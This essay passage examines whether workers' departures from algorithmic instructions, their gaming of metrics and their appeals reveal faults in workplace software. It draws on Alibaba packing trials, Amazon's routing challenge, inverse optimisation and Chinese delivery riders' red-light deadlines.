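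Critics who make the argument about control conclude that workers need power over the system itself. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that hearing about new software shortly before an employer installs it gives workers no real influence, and that collective bargaining has to cover whether to introduce a system and how to design it. They also want employers to be required to suspend harmful systems. A collective agreement of this kind could settle what the software minimises and how quickly targets may rise, and could forbid the operator to use a report against the person who made it.

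Adams ultimately wants to replace capitalism and judges these systems by how they affect that struggle. By this standard, software that an operator improved with workers' advice might count as a setback if it made the workers less inclined to organise. A reader can accept the argument about w without sharing that aim.

### What makes disclosure safe

Workers don't always hold back effort. *When Piece Rates Work* describes cotton spinning in Lancashire, where firms and workers negotiated lists of standard piece rates. The firms refrained from cutting the rates, and the workers from restricting their effort. Community standards enforced the lists, which gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques.

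The warehouse picker and the operator could make a similar deal. Suppose they agree to raise the target from 100 items an hour to 110, keep it there for two years and increase the hourly wage from $20 to $21. The operator's labour cost per item falls from 20 cents to about 19. The picker earns an extra dollar an hour, loses just under five minutes of rest an hour and no longer has to hide the remaining seven minutes.

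The deal depends on how well the promise binds the firm. In the models Cardella and Depew review, fast workers typically imitate slow ones when the firm can't commit to future pay. A firm can also easily get around a promise by keeping its word to existing workers but putting new ones on the job at a lower rate, or by reclassifying the job. An operator can break a promise by accident if a model retrains on last month's scans and raises the target. A modern version of the Lancashire lists would have to specify which data the model may learn from.

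Competition between employers may offer some protection too. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in their experiments, but labour market competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A courier who can easily move to another app has less to fear from appearing fast. But couriers who leave an app usually lose the ratings they earned there.

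Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This suggests that disclosure need not harm workers. However, the experiment tested consultation, which Aloisi and De Stefano consider too weak. German law also gives works councils a say over technology that monitors staff, so workers there may be in a stronger position to speak up than most couriers.

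Bargaining makes it safer to speak, but it doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. A union negotiator who wants longer delivery time limits has the same reason as any courier to overstate the wait for a lift. The negotiator may be more careful because they have to face the same managers again next year, and they can also demand the building's delivery records.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about values, above all how much the burden on workers should count. The rest turns on four questions of fact:

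- Do deviations, gaming, complaints and appeals track faults? People who favour listening to workers expect a likelihood ratio well above 1, while the argument from self-interest predicts one close to 1.
- Can anyone trust the reports in bulk? Pooling many reports can expose a pattern that no single courier sees, but it can't recover what people were too afraid to report.
- What do operators do with what they learn? If they mostly repair faults, workers gain by speaking. If they mostly raise targets and close loopholes, workers are right to keep their tricks to themselves.
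- Does training on these signals spoil them? Once a complaint can change how a model behaves, people have more reason to make false ones, and once a model can learn a worker's trick, the worker has more reason to hide it.

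## Do departures from an algorithm's instructions show where it is wrong?

A courier may ignore a suggested route because they know a gate is locked, prefer a street with a good coffee shop, or have misread the map. The operator's records show the same departure in all three cases, but only the locked gate indicates a fault in the routing software. An operator that treated every departure as a correction would also change its routes to reflect couriers' personal preferences and mistakes.

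Departures still have some advantages over complaints. Software can log them without the worker writing anything, so there are far more of them. They are also harder to fake than a request for more time, because the courier has to ride the detour.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

The most direct evidence comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Packers there get instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. The instructions are meant to waste as little box space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages and that the departures slowed packing. In a summary, the same team (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reported that workers usually switched to a larger box, which also uses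 more material.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better way to pack. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't carry out the instruction exactly, or doesn't want to. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives orders with many items or unusually shaped items as examples of those that are hard to pack as instructed.

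An information deviation differs from a complexity deviation in that the worker's solution is better than the algorithm's. For example, a packer who knows that a winter coat squashes flat may get it into a smaller box than its recorded dimensions would allow, and the finished parcel shows that the packer was right. If another packer gives up on fitting eleven items into a tight box and takes a bigger one, the parcel doesn't show that the algorithm's box was too small. Complexity deviations should also become more common as orders get bigger and more awkward, while information deviations should cluster around items that the software has measured badly. Packers at Alibaba usually departed from the instructions by choosing a larger box, and departures slowed the work, so complexity probably explains more of them than information does.

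The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and a new algorithm adjusted the recommendation for these "targeted packages" in advance. They tested it from 27 August to 9 September 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, and randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8 per cent of targeted packages with the new algorithm, compared with 29.5 per cent with the original, and the average packing time for targeted packages was 4.5 per cent lower. Miller reports that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year, because faster packing saves more than the extra cardboard costs.

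The fall in switching is partly a matter of definition. If the software recommends the box that the worker would have taken anyway, the departure disappears from the records although the parcel is the same. The fall in packing time is better evidence that something improved, but its cause is less clear. If the whole saving came from avoided switches, each switch must have added nearly four-fifths of an average packing time (4.5 divided by 5.7), which is possible if the worker has to empty the box and start again. But larger boxes may also be quicker to fill for workers who would have obeyed the original instruction. In that case, the original objective left out the time it takes to fill any tight box, and the departures identified only the tight boxes that workers gave up on.

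The trial can't settle this, because the researchers did not change the algorithm's objective and instead corrected its recommendations where they expected workers to depart from them. It also doesn't show whether tight boxes were harder on packers' hands, because it measured only switching and speed.

### Planning around people who disobey

*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) applies the same approach to simulated drivers. The system recommends routes, learns how often drivers follow them and plans accordingly. Average travel time came within 2 per cent of what perfect obedience would achieve. It was only 0.2 per cent shorter than under a system that wrongly assumed everyone would obey, though the researchers expect a larger gain on more complex road networks. The method models how likely drivers are to refuse a route, but not why,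 and the goal of the recommendations stays the same.

An operator can therefore get better at predicting departures without finding the fault behind them. The platform in the tower-block example could learn which buildings make couriers late and quote customers later delivery times for them, but still give couriers deadlines that allow no time for the lift.

A high rate of obedience is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who either take the recommended route or fall back on a familiar one. When the two routes are the same, the planner learns nothing about a traveller's willingness to comply, so to learn more it has to recommend an unfamiliar route. Similarly, if software mostly recommends what people would have done anyway, its records will show a lot of obedience but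 contain little information about how willing people are to comply.

### Amazon's drivers as the experts

Amazon treated departures as knowledge, whereas Alibaba treated them mainly as a nuisance to predict. Amazon's software gives van drivers an order in which to visit their stops, and drivers often change it. In 2021 the company and MIT launched a competition, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, for models that would take those changes into account. Amazon Science's announcement, *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, explained that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go well together. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), who work for Amazon's cloud computing business, write that the changes also happen because what drivers prefer doesn't necessarily match the time, cost or distance that routing software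 minimises.

In the competition described in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), competitors received 6,112 routes that Amazon's drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Their models then had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 further routes, and were scored on how closely they matched the driver's order. Amazon graded the routes as low, medium or high quality, using criteria related to drivers' experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It tested the models only on high-quality routes, so it didn't assume that every driver was right.

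In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), who won the $100,000 first prize, compared 1,107 high-quality routes that drivers took with the quickest possible ones. The drivers' routes took 12.9 per cent more travel time, or about 23 minutes. The researchers infer that drivers were probably respecting constraints that travel time leaves out. For example, drivers tended to finish each of Amazon's planning zones before starting the next, and forcing the quickest routes to do the same lengthened them by 3.5 per cent, about a quarter of the gap. Drivers may have had good reasons for the rest. Merchán and colleagues' figures show that serving the stops takes 4.5 hours of an average 8.1-hour route, so a longer drive could save time overall if it made the stops quick enough.

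But the experts weren't better at everything. Cook and colleagues counted 647 stops where the driver's order missed a delivery window the customer had been given, compared with about 690 for routes they computed without considering the windows. Adding the windows to their best model made its predictions of what drivers would do significantly worse. A model that learns to route like these drivers also learns to give little weight to delivery windows, which customers might well call a fault.

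The data have a more serious gap, because Amazon didn't release the routes its software had proposed. Competitors could see only the routes the drivers took. Cook and colleagues think the broad shape of each route probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the local adjustments from the drivers, but nobody outside the company can check which parts the drivers changed.

### Working back from a route to its costs

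*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) used Amazon's data to estimate what drivers were minimising. Inverse optimisation starts with the routes people took and looks for road weights that would give those routes the lowest total, whereas ordinary optimisation starts with the weights and finds the route.

The method assumes that the driver minimises some unknown cost. Each link between two places gets a weight, and the cost of a route is the sum of the weights of its links. Let θ stand for all the weights, x̂ for the route the driver took, x for any route that visits the same stops, and c(θ, x) for the cost of a route under those weights. A simple measure of how badly the weights fit is

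c(θ, x̂) − min c(θ, x)

where the minimum is over all the possible routes. This is how much more the driver's route costs than the cheapest one, and it is zero when the driver's route is the cheapest.

Unfortunately it is also zero when every weight is zero, because then all routes are free. To rule out that useless answer, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues demand a margin. They count the links that appear in one route but not the other, call the number d(x̂, x), and use the loss

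c(θ, x̂) − min [c(θ, x) − d(x̂, x)]

The driver's route must now have a lower total weight than every alternative, by a wider margin the more the alternative differs from it. The algorithm goes through the observed routes one at a time. For each, it finds the alternative that achieves the minimum, raises the weights of links that only that alternative uses, and lowers the weights of links that only the driver used.

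Suppose a van leaves a depot D to visit stops A, B and C. Driving takes 10 minutes between D and A, 12 between D and B, 10 between D and C, 4 between A and B, 7 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. If direction doesn't matter, there are three possible round trips. The software recommends D–A–B–C–D, which takes 29 minutes, but the driver goes D–A–C–B–D, which takes 34.

The driver used A–C and B–D where the software would have used A–B and C–D, so the routes differ by four links. With driving times as the starting weights, the loss is 34 − (29 − 4) = 9. If each update moves a weight by one minute, the costs change as follows:

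| Round trip | Driving time | Learned cost after one update | Learned cost after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| D–A–B–C–D (recommended) | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| D–A–C–B–D (driven) | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| D–B–A–C–D | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Loss | 9 | 5 | 1 |

After two updates the driver's route has the lowest total time, and a third would bring the loss to zero. The new weights reproduce the driver's choice, but so would others. Adding six minutes to either A–B or C–D alone raises the recommended route's total to 35 minutes and leaves the driver's at 34. Seeing more of the driver's routes can help narrow down which segment is wrong. If the driver also avoids A–B on days when C isn't on the list, the trouble probably lies between A and B.

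Even a hundred such routes can't show whether that road has a dangerous junction, which the operator would want to know about, or just a dull view. The method also doesn't recognise mistakes, because it assumes that the driver always chose the best option. Random slips largely cancel out over many routes, but a bad habit that most drivers share becomes part of their estimated preferences.

### What the competition score measures

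Amazon's score multiplies a measure of how far a model's order of stops differs from the driver's by a second measure that also takes travel times into account. The score is zero when the two orders match exactly. On Cook and colleagues' routes, a random order scored about 0.915, and the quickest route scored 0.070.

A general version of inverse optimisation scored 0.0535 on the competition's test routes, which would have placed it 11th among the 48 models in the final round. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second.

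Much of what they added came from Amazon's own labels. Each planning zone has a code such as B-11.2H, and drivers tended to move between zones with similar codes. The tailored version penalised routes that broke this pattern, which made it much better at imitating drivers. But a driver who follows Amazon's codes may simply be following the software's plan, so part of the score probably rewards a model for reproducing instructions that Amazon already had.

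The weights raise a similar doubt. The tailored method started with the straight-line distances between zones as weights and changed them by 28.6 per cent on average. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that an increase means drivers find a link less desirable than its distance implies. But straight-line distance ignores rivers and one-way streets, so some of the changes may reflect only the road layout, not drivers' preferences.

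### Overrides that make things worse

Neither Alibaba nor Amazon tested what would happen if workers had to obey. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, came close to testing this with its pricing software. Algorithms set most of its prices, but managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override them with a bigger discount. They may do this because they have noticed a change in fashion that isn't yet in the sales data. They also apply the same discount in every country, even when demand differs between countries.

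*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and randomly blocked some of the overrides that a company measure predicted would do badly, which raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every quality. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits overall, apparently because it stopped good overrides along with bad ones. Overrides that the measure had rated highly increased profits.

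The company could therefore sort useful overrides from harmful ones in advance by comparing the profit margins it expected at the algorithm's price and at the manager's. But this method assumes that the operator's objective is the right one. If a delivery platform judged couriers' detours by predicted deliveries per hour, it would reject a slower road taken for safety as well as one taken for coffee.

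Judges did worse than Zalando's managers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overruled it, 90 per cent of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

A recent experiment in Peru points the other way. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency to randomize whether a manager or an algorithm assigned analysts their cases. Using the algorithm instead of managers reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers evidently knew something useful that the algorithm didn't take into account.

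The judges and the Zalando managers used the algorithm as a tool and weren't managed by it. They had authority to overrule it, and their next shift didn't depend on its score. A courier who loses points for every detour will probably save detours for when they matter, which should make each one more informative. But following instructions can leave couriers and packers wet or tired, so they have more reason than a judge to depart for their own comfort. The results from courts and pricing are a reason not to assume that people who depart know better, but they don't show how often managed workers are right to depart.

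Ride-hailing drivers are closer to the couriers' position. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a large Asian platform that recommends where drivers should go to find their next passenger. The software is designed to make the whole system efficient, which may not suit a driver sent to a quiet district. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that didn't fit their experience of that place and time, which suggests they were using local knowledge. They were also less likely to follow one when other drivers were doing something else. When drivers copy one another, a hundred departures give the platform much less information than a hundred separate judgments would.

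Operators can also stop departures altogether. *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (Shopifreaks, July 2026) summarised a Business Insider report on software that rechecks warehouse staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move. Managers were overriding, disabling or dodging the software, and Amazon planned stricter enforcement. Enforcement would leave fewer departures on record whether the managers had been right or wrong.

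### Telling the reasons apart

To interpret a departure, an operator needs to know what the software recommended, what the worker did and how it turned out. With all three, the operator can look for patterns and test a guess about their cause by varying one factor at random. Amazon's public data don't include the software's recommendations.

| Reason for departing | Pattern to expect | Test |
|---|---|---|
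| The objective leaves out a cost | Workers who don't copy one another depart at the same building or with the same item, and experienced workers do so more | Recommend what the workers do, and compare all the costs |
| The instruction is hard to follow | Departures increase with the number of items or steps, and new workers depart more | Keep the instruction but make it easier, for example with a picture |
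| The departure suits the worker | Departures save the worker time or effort, and the operator's results are no better or get worse | Recommend what the workers do, and measure their burden as well as the operator's costs |

Corrections and shortcuts can follow similar patterns. Experienced workers also know more shortcuts, for example, so a departure that is common among them isn't always a correction. The experiments are more reliable, but somebody has to decide which costs to count.

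Suppose a packer earns $20 an hour, and a larger box costs the operator 6 cents more than a tight one but saves 15 seconds of packing. The time saved is worth about 8 cents, so the operator gains by switching. Software that minimizes only the cost of cardboard has the wrong objective by the operator's own standard, and packers who choose the larger box are correcting its error.

If the larger box saves only 5 seconds, the time is worth less than 3 cents, and every switch costs the operator a little over 3 cents. By the operator's standard, the packers are now only making their own work easier. If tight boxes also give them sore hands, the software still leaves out a harm, but it is a harm to the packers. The operator can't tell from the records of who took which box whether it ought to pay 3 cents a parcel to spare them.

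## What do gaming and workarounds reveal?

When a packer takes a larger box than the software recommended, the records show a mismatch. Gaming is harder to notice because it produces a good score, so the operator has no obvious reason to look into it. But gaming can be more specific than a complaint, because people do it where the measure differs from what the operator wants. If couriers tap "delivered" early only in tower blocks, for example, that pattern shows which buildings the schedule allows too little time for.

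### What happens to work that earns no reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a warehouse worker puts a units of effort into speed, which the scanner records, and q units into care, which it doesn't. The worker willingly gives eight units a shift. Any effort beyond that is tiring and costs the worker (a + q − 8)²/2 dollars. The operator gains 12√a + 12√q dollars, so both kinds of effort are useful, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

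On a fixed wage, the worker gives eight units of effort and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care, so the operator can ask for four of each. The operator then adds a bonus of $1 per unit of speed. Moving a unit from care to speed takes no extra effort and earns a dollar, so care falls to zero. The worker also adds a ninth unit of speed, and stops there because the added tiredness of doing more would outweigh the extra pay.

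| Pay | Speed | Care | Operator's gain, before wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $48 |
| Bonus for speed | 9 | 0 | $36 |
| The same bonus for speed and care, if the operator could measure both | 4.5 | 4.5 | $51 |

With the bonus for speed, the recorded figure more than doubles while the operator's gain falls by a quarter. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. It also suggests that if workers stop doing something once a reward is introduced, the reward probably fails to count it. Real workers seldom stop altogether, since many take some pride in careful work, so the change may be gradual.

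### Gaming or improvement?

A higher score can also mean that people have become better at the job. Miller, Milli and Hardt define the difference in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019). A person's response to a scoring rule is improvement if it causes a better outcome, and gaming if it changes the score but not the outcome. To tell them apart, an observer has to make a causal judgment about what the outcome would have been if the person had behaved differently.

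Suppose two couriers each cut six minutes from their recorded delivery time at a tower block. One taps "delivered" in the lobby, before taking the meal upstairs. The other has persuaded the porter to open the service lift. Their delivery records look the same, so only someone who knows that using the lift gets the meal there sooner and tapping early doesn't can tell which courier has improved.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats this difficulty as a way to learn. In its model, a decision-maker doesn't know which recorded features affect the outcome, and finds out by observing what happens when people change them. For example, a platform may notice that couriers who phone customers in advance have fewer failed deliveries. It starts to reward phone calls, and soon all the couriers make them. If failed deliveries then fall, the calls help.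 If not, the couriers who already phoned were probably more careful in general.

*Strategic Classification* (2015) uses the word "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, so falsely tapping "delivered" wouldn't count as gaming. But a false tap raises the score just as an honest workaround does, and it can point to the same shortage of time, so an operator has reason to study both.

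### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such tricks. Cheon followed Amazon warehouse workers in three online communities for two years and interviewed 16 of them, at 16 warehouses in 12 American states.

Nearly all the workers described gaps between the work they did and the work the system recorded. Scanners logged them out in the middle of a task. Their figures fell when a conveyor belt stopped. Workers who restocked packing stations or trained colleagues scanned little or nothing, so somebody had to enter their work by hand. The rate also counted a chocolate bar and a popcorn machine as one item each.

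Workers responded with what they call tricks. One stower, whose job is to put goods on shelves, described receiving ten copies of a book. The standard procedure is to scan each copy, shelve it and scan the shelf. The stower instead scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved the whole pile at once, which made the stower look very fast.

The trick gets all ten books onto the shelf sooner, even though it sounds like gaming, but the stower may miscount the pile. Suppose the trick saves 34 seconds a pile, and a miscount takes ten minutes to find and correct. The operator then saves time overall only if the stower miscounts fewer than about one pile in 18. The scan rate can't show whether that is the case because it doesn't measure accuracy, yet the same worker told Cheon that mismatches between recorded and actual stock were Amazon's biggest issue.

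Other tricks are easier to interpret. Pickers took small items first to build up their rate, which gave them more time for heavy ones later. This suggests that the measure ignores size. Some opened a menu screen before going to the toilet because time spent on that screen didn't count against them. A picker whose items were too far apart could log out, wait five minutes for the software to give the route to somebody else, and log in again for a better one. A colleague then had to fetch the widely spaced items.

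When a worker has a gap between scans, some managers accept the worker's explanation and clear the record, while others give a warning. Several workers said that it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One worker also said that managers hid hours in the system to protect their own figures. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, hiding ten of those hours raises its recorded throughput from 100 items an hour to 111. The figures that reach the people who maintain the software may therefore reflect managers' tricks as well as workers'.

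Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers and didn't observe the warehouses directly, so their study can't show how common each trick is. They also suspect that workers kept some tricks to themselves. The tricks that workers shared mostly helped keep productivity rates high, which is what management wants. Workers may be least willing to tell a researcher about tricks that would harm the operator more.

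### Drivers and couriers

Many of the tactics platform workers use are direct attempts to raise their pay. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told a local television station that they switched off their apps together, waited for fares to rise and switched them on again.

Suppose the fare rises with the number of ride requests per logged-in driver. If 20 drivers are waiting for 20 passengers, there is one request per driver. If 15 of the drivers log off, there are four requests per driver, and the fare rises although all 20 drivers are still in the car park. The tactic reveals a specific flaw in the formula: it treats logged-in drivers as the only ones available. The tactic doesn't show whether ordinary fares are too low, because drivers would gain from it whatever the ordinary fare was.

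Around the same time, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash formed a group called #DeclineNow, which urged members to refuse orders paying less than $7 so that the app would offer more. Refusing every low-paying order is a form of bargaining. If couriers instead refuse orders from one restaurant even when the fee is good, they have probably learned that its kitchen is slow and that the fee doesn't cover the wait. Which orders couriers refuse is therefore more informative than how many they refuse. Refusing too many orders can also leave riders with fewer to choose from, as happened to freelance riders in 2020, according to Chuang's translation of the magazine report on Chinese riders.

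Workers also learn tactics from one another. Cheon and Erickson review earlier research which found that food couriers rely on their social networks to learn how to choose tasks, hours and vehicles. When workers copy a tactic, the number who use it becomes less informative, as it did with the ride-hailing drivers, but a tactic that spreads quickly is also easier to study.

An operator can sort these tactics by asking whether a better measure would remove the reason for them. A courier gains nothing by tapping early if the deadline allows time for the lift, but someone who fakes their location to clock in from home would still gain under a perfectly fair system.

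| Tactic | What it reveals | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers log off together until fares rise | The fare formula counts only logged-in drivers | Exploitable payment rule |
| Couriers refuse every offer below a set sum | The platform will pay more if enough people refuse | Exploitable payment rule |
| Couriers refuse orders from one slow restaurant | The fee doesn't cover the wait | Omitted cost |
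| Pickers take small items first | The rate ignores size and weight | Omitted cost |
| Pickers open a menu screen before going to the toilet | The rate allows no time for it | Omitted cost |
| Riders tap "delivered" while waiting for a lift | The deadline doesn't allow for the wait | Omitted cost, behind a false record |
| Workers clock in with a fake location | The app trusts the phone's position | Plain fraud |
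| Riders pass an identity check with someone else's photo | The check accepts saved pictures | Usually plain fraud |

Photo checks show why the last entry includes the word "usually". According to Chuang's translation, Meituan's spot check gave riders five minutes to stop and photograph themselves in uniform. Those who failed risked a fine of 300 to 1,000 yuan or a suspension. One rider whose account Meituan had blocked worked on his wife's account and passed the check with his own face. Others kept someone else's picture ready. A saved picture could hide an unauthorised rider, but it could also spare a legitimate one from having to stop and undress in a rainstorm.

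### How Chinese riders came to run red lights

Food delivery in China is the best-documented case of a workaround that exposed an omitted cost. A former Meituan station manager told the magazine Renwu that the longest time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by breaking traffic laws. One in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order, which he estimated saved five minutes each time. Another calculated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. The app sometimes encouraged riding against traffic by giving riders walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic.

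Chuang's translation reports that freelance Meituan riders lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. Riders also had accidents, which the delivery records didn't show. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports that couriers for parcel and food companies in Shanghai were involved in 325 road accidents in the first half of 2019, which killed five people and injured 324. Meituan and its rival Ele.me each accounted for about a third.

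Running a red light does bring the meal sooner, unlike an early tap. The riders achieved the speed that the measure stood for but gave up safety, which it left out, as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives up care. The objective was clearly misspecified by the standard of traffic law, but it may not have been by the operator's standard, as long as the riders and the public bore the consequences of the accidents.

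Caixin calls the feedback between faster riding and shorter limits a vicious cycle. Suppose a lawful trip takes 30 minutes and the limit is 32. Riders aim to arrive two minutes early, to be safe. Each month the platform sets the new limit at last month's average time plus one minute. The second month's limit is then 31 minutes, and riders have to break the law to arrive two minutes early. The limit keeps falling by a minute a month. By the fourth month it is 29 minutes, and even riders who leave no spare time can't lawfully arrive on time.

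It is unclear how much of the reduction came from this cycle. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss the subject with Renwu. The former station manager remembered three notices between 2016 and 2019 in which Meituan told riders to speed up, so people at the company evidently decided on some of the cuts.

### Six years of repairs

Renwu published its investigation in September 2020, and both platforms responded within about a day. Meituan promised the eight extra minutes described earlier. Ele.me let customers offer riders five or ten extra minutes, which critics said shifted responsibility to the customer. In July 2021, Chinese government agencies told delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for judging riders. But that November, a rider said in *Battle the algorithms* (Seow and Zhang, 2021) that speeding past red lights was often still the only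 way to finish on time.

The companies then changed the penalty. Meituan began replacing fines for lateness with a points system in 2022, starting with riders attached to delivery stations. It tried a similar system for freelance riders in Quanzhou in December 2024 and later extended it nationwide. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人*, reports that riders who are late too often now lose points instead of money, and may have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

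In July 2026, after the major platforms had begun phasing out the fines, China's national radio reported that riders were still breaking traffic rules fairly often. The fines were only part of the pressure on them. One rider said that more than half of all orders would be late if nobody ran red lights. Another said that the platform still set on-time targets for each area and station, and that missing them could affect riders' income (中国之声, *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间*, 2026).

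Sources disagree about whether the deadlines already allowed for traffic lights. The newspaper reporters 苏 and 姬 (2026), in *让外卖骑手安心等红灯*, write that platforms counted only riding time and hadn't fully considered the wait. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 (2026), in *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著*, says estimates already included the average wait. 云飞 (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化*, reports that in June 2026 Meituan was also promoting an algorithm that added time based on the average stop at each junction.

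An average allowance for waiting at red lights can make forecasts accurate overall and still reward riders for running the lights. If the allowance is two minutes per trip, a rider who happens to wait four minutes falls two minutes behind, while one who runs every light finishes two minutes ahead.

On 31 July 2026, Meituan and the traffic police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, began extending riders' delivery deadlines by the time they actually wait at red lights at 1,100 junctions. The police supply data from the traffic signals, and Meituan combines them with the rider's position. A rider who runs a light gets no extra time for it, while one who waits gets more time for every order they are carrying. Riders still have some reason to run lights, because doing so can leave time for another order later.

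According to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天* (2026), riders suggested in 2022 that time be added for red lights, four years before the new rule. Their suggestion and their violations both pointed to the missing time, but neither gave Meituan the traffic-signal data it needed to measure each wait. The rule works only when the rider has navigation switched on, and experienced riders who know the streets often leave it off.

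Other rules changed in the same year. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) reports that on 13 August, Meituan, Taobao and JD promised to introduce the red-light rule in Beijing and to allow more time in severe weather. A rider in Tianjin said that orders normally limited to 30 minutes had allowed about 50 during heavy rain. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that platforms have also begun showing customers a range of arrival times instead of a single time. By 10 November, 18 large Chinese platforms had signed agreements on their labour rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. 赵 reports that Meituan and Taobao dropped fines for late delivery altogether.

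All these repairs respond to much the same evidence, but they burden different people. A longer limit makes the customer wait, a points system still penalizes the rider for being late, but less, and counting the actual wait requires a city to share its data. The riders' violations showed that the deadlines left something out, but not which of these burdens was worth accepting.

### A test for a widening gap

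An operator can check whether a tactic is harmless by comparing the measure with an outcome that somebody else records. Courty and Marschke (2008) developed the underlying idea in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*. They estimate how closely a measure follows an organisation's true goal before and after the organisation starts to reward the measure. If the connection weakens, the reward has probably distorted the measure. They found some evidence of such distortion in a public-sector organisation.

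The same comparison works when a tactic spreads. Honest couriers run six minutes late in the tower block. Suppose 40 per cent of couriers adopt one of three tactics that each remove the recorded delay. Suppose also that the platform has door scans and police accident records.

| Tactic | Average recorded delay | Average delay at the customer's door | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping "delivered" in the lobby | Falls from 6 minutes to 3.6 | Stays at 6 minutes | No change |
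| Using a faster service lift | Falls from 6 minutes to 3.6 | Falls from 6 minutes to 3.6 | No change |
| Running red lights on the way | Falls from 6 minutes to 3.6 | Falls from 6 minutes to 3.6 | Rise |

Door scans expose the early taps, but they make running red lights look like an improvement. So the operator has to choose an outcome that reflects the standard it cares about, and the workers and managers whose scores depend on that outcome shouldn't record it.

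It also helps to compare the averages of recorded and actual times, and not only the correlation between them. If every courier taps exactly six minutes early, every record is wrong by six minutes, but the couriers' ranking by speed and the correlation stay the same.

Suzhou's police records are a useful independent measure because the platforms don't produce them. 央视新闻 reported that in roughly the first month of the new rule, riders' red-light violations in the urban area fell by 27.5 per cent and accidents involving riders fell by 12.4 per cent, compared with the preceding period of equal length. The fall in accidents is more persuasive, since recorded violations also depend on how many riders the police catch. But the city had announced rewards for law-abiding riders and compulsory rest as part of the same reform, and the published figures include no comparison area.

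The staggered start allows a better comparison. Meituan's version began in two districts on 31 July, while Taobao's began in the city's Huqiu district and in nearby Kunshan on 17 August. If accidents fell among Meituan's riders in the first two districts during the 17 days between the two dates, but not among Taobao's riders in Huqiu and Kunshan, the new rule would be a likely cause. If both fell equally, the weather, the rewards or stricter policing would be a better explanation.

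## Do complaints and appeals find real errors?

Appeals look like the easiest signal to check. A driver who appeals against deactivation points to one decision, explains why they think it was wrong and usually gets an answer, whereas a courier who taps "delivered" early leaves a false record that somebody else has to interpret. But good figures on appeals are scarce, and even a complete count of successful appeals can't show how many decisions were wrong. If 30 per cent of appeals succeed, for example, it doesn't follow that 30 per cent of all the decisions were wrong.

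### Who counts the appeals

Uber says its app gives a deactivated driver the reason, a button to request a review and a way to upload photos, videos or documents, and that a person evaluates every appeal. The company's policy for Colorado, Uber (2026), offers a review of any decision that removes access for more than seven days, "outside of the most serious cases". Some of the harshest decisions may therefore never lead to an appeal. Neither Uber nor Lyft shared recent deactivation figures with Capital & Main for *Striking Back*.

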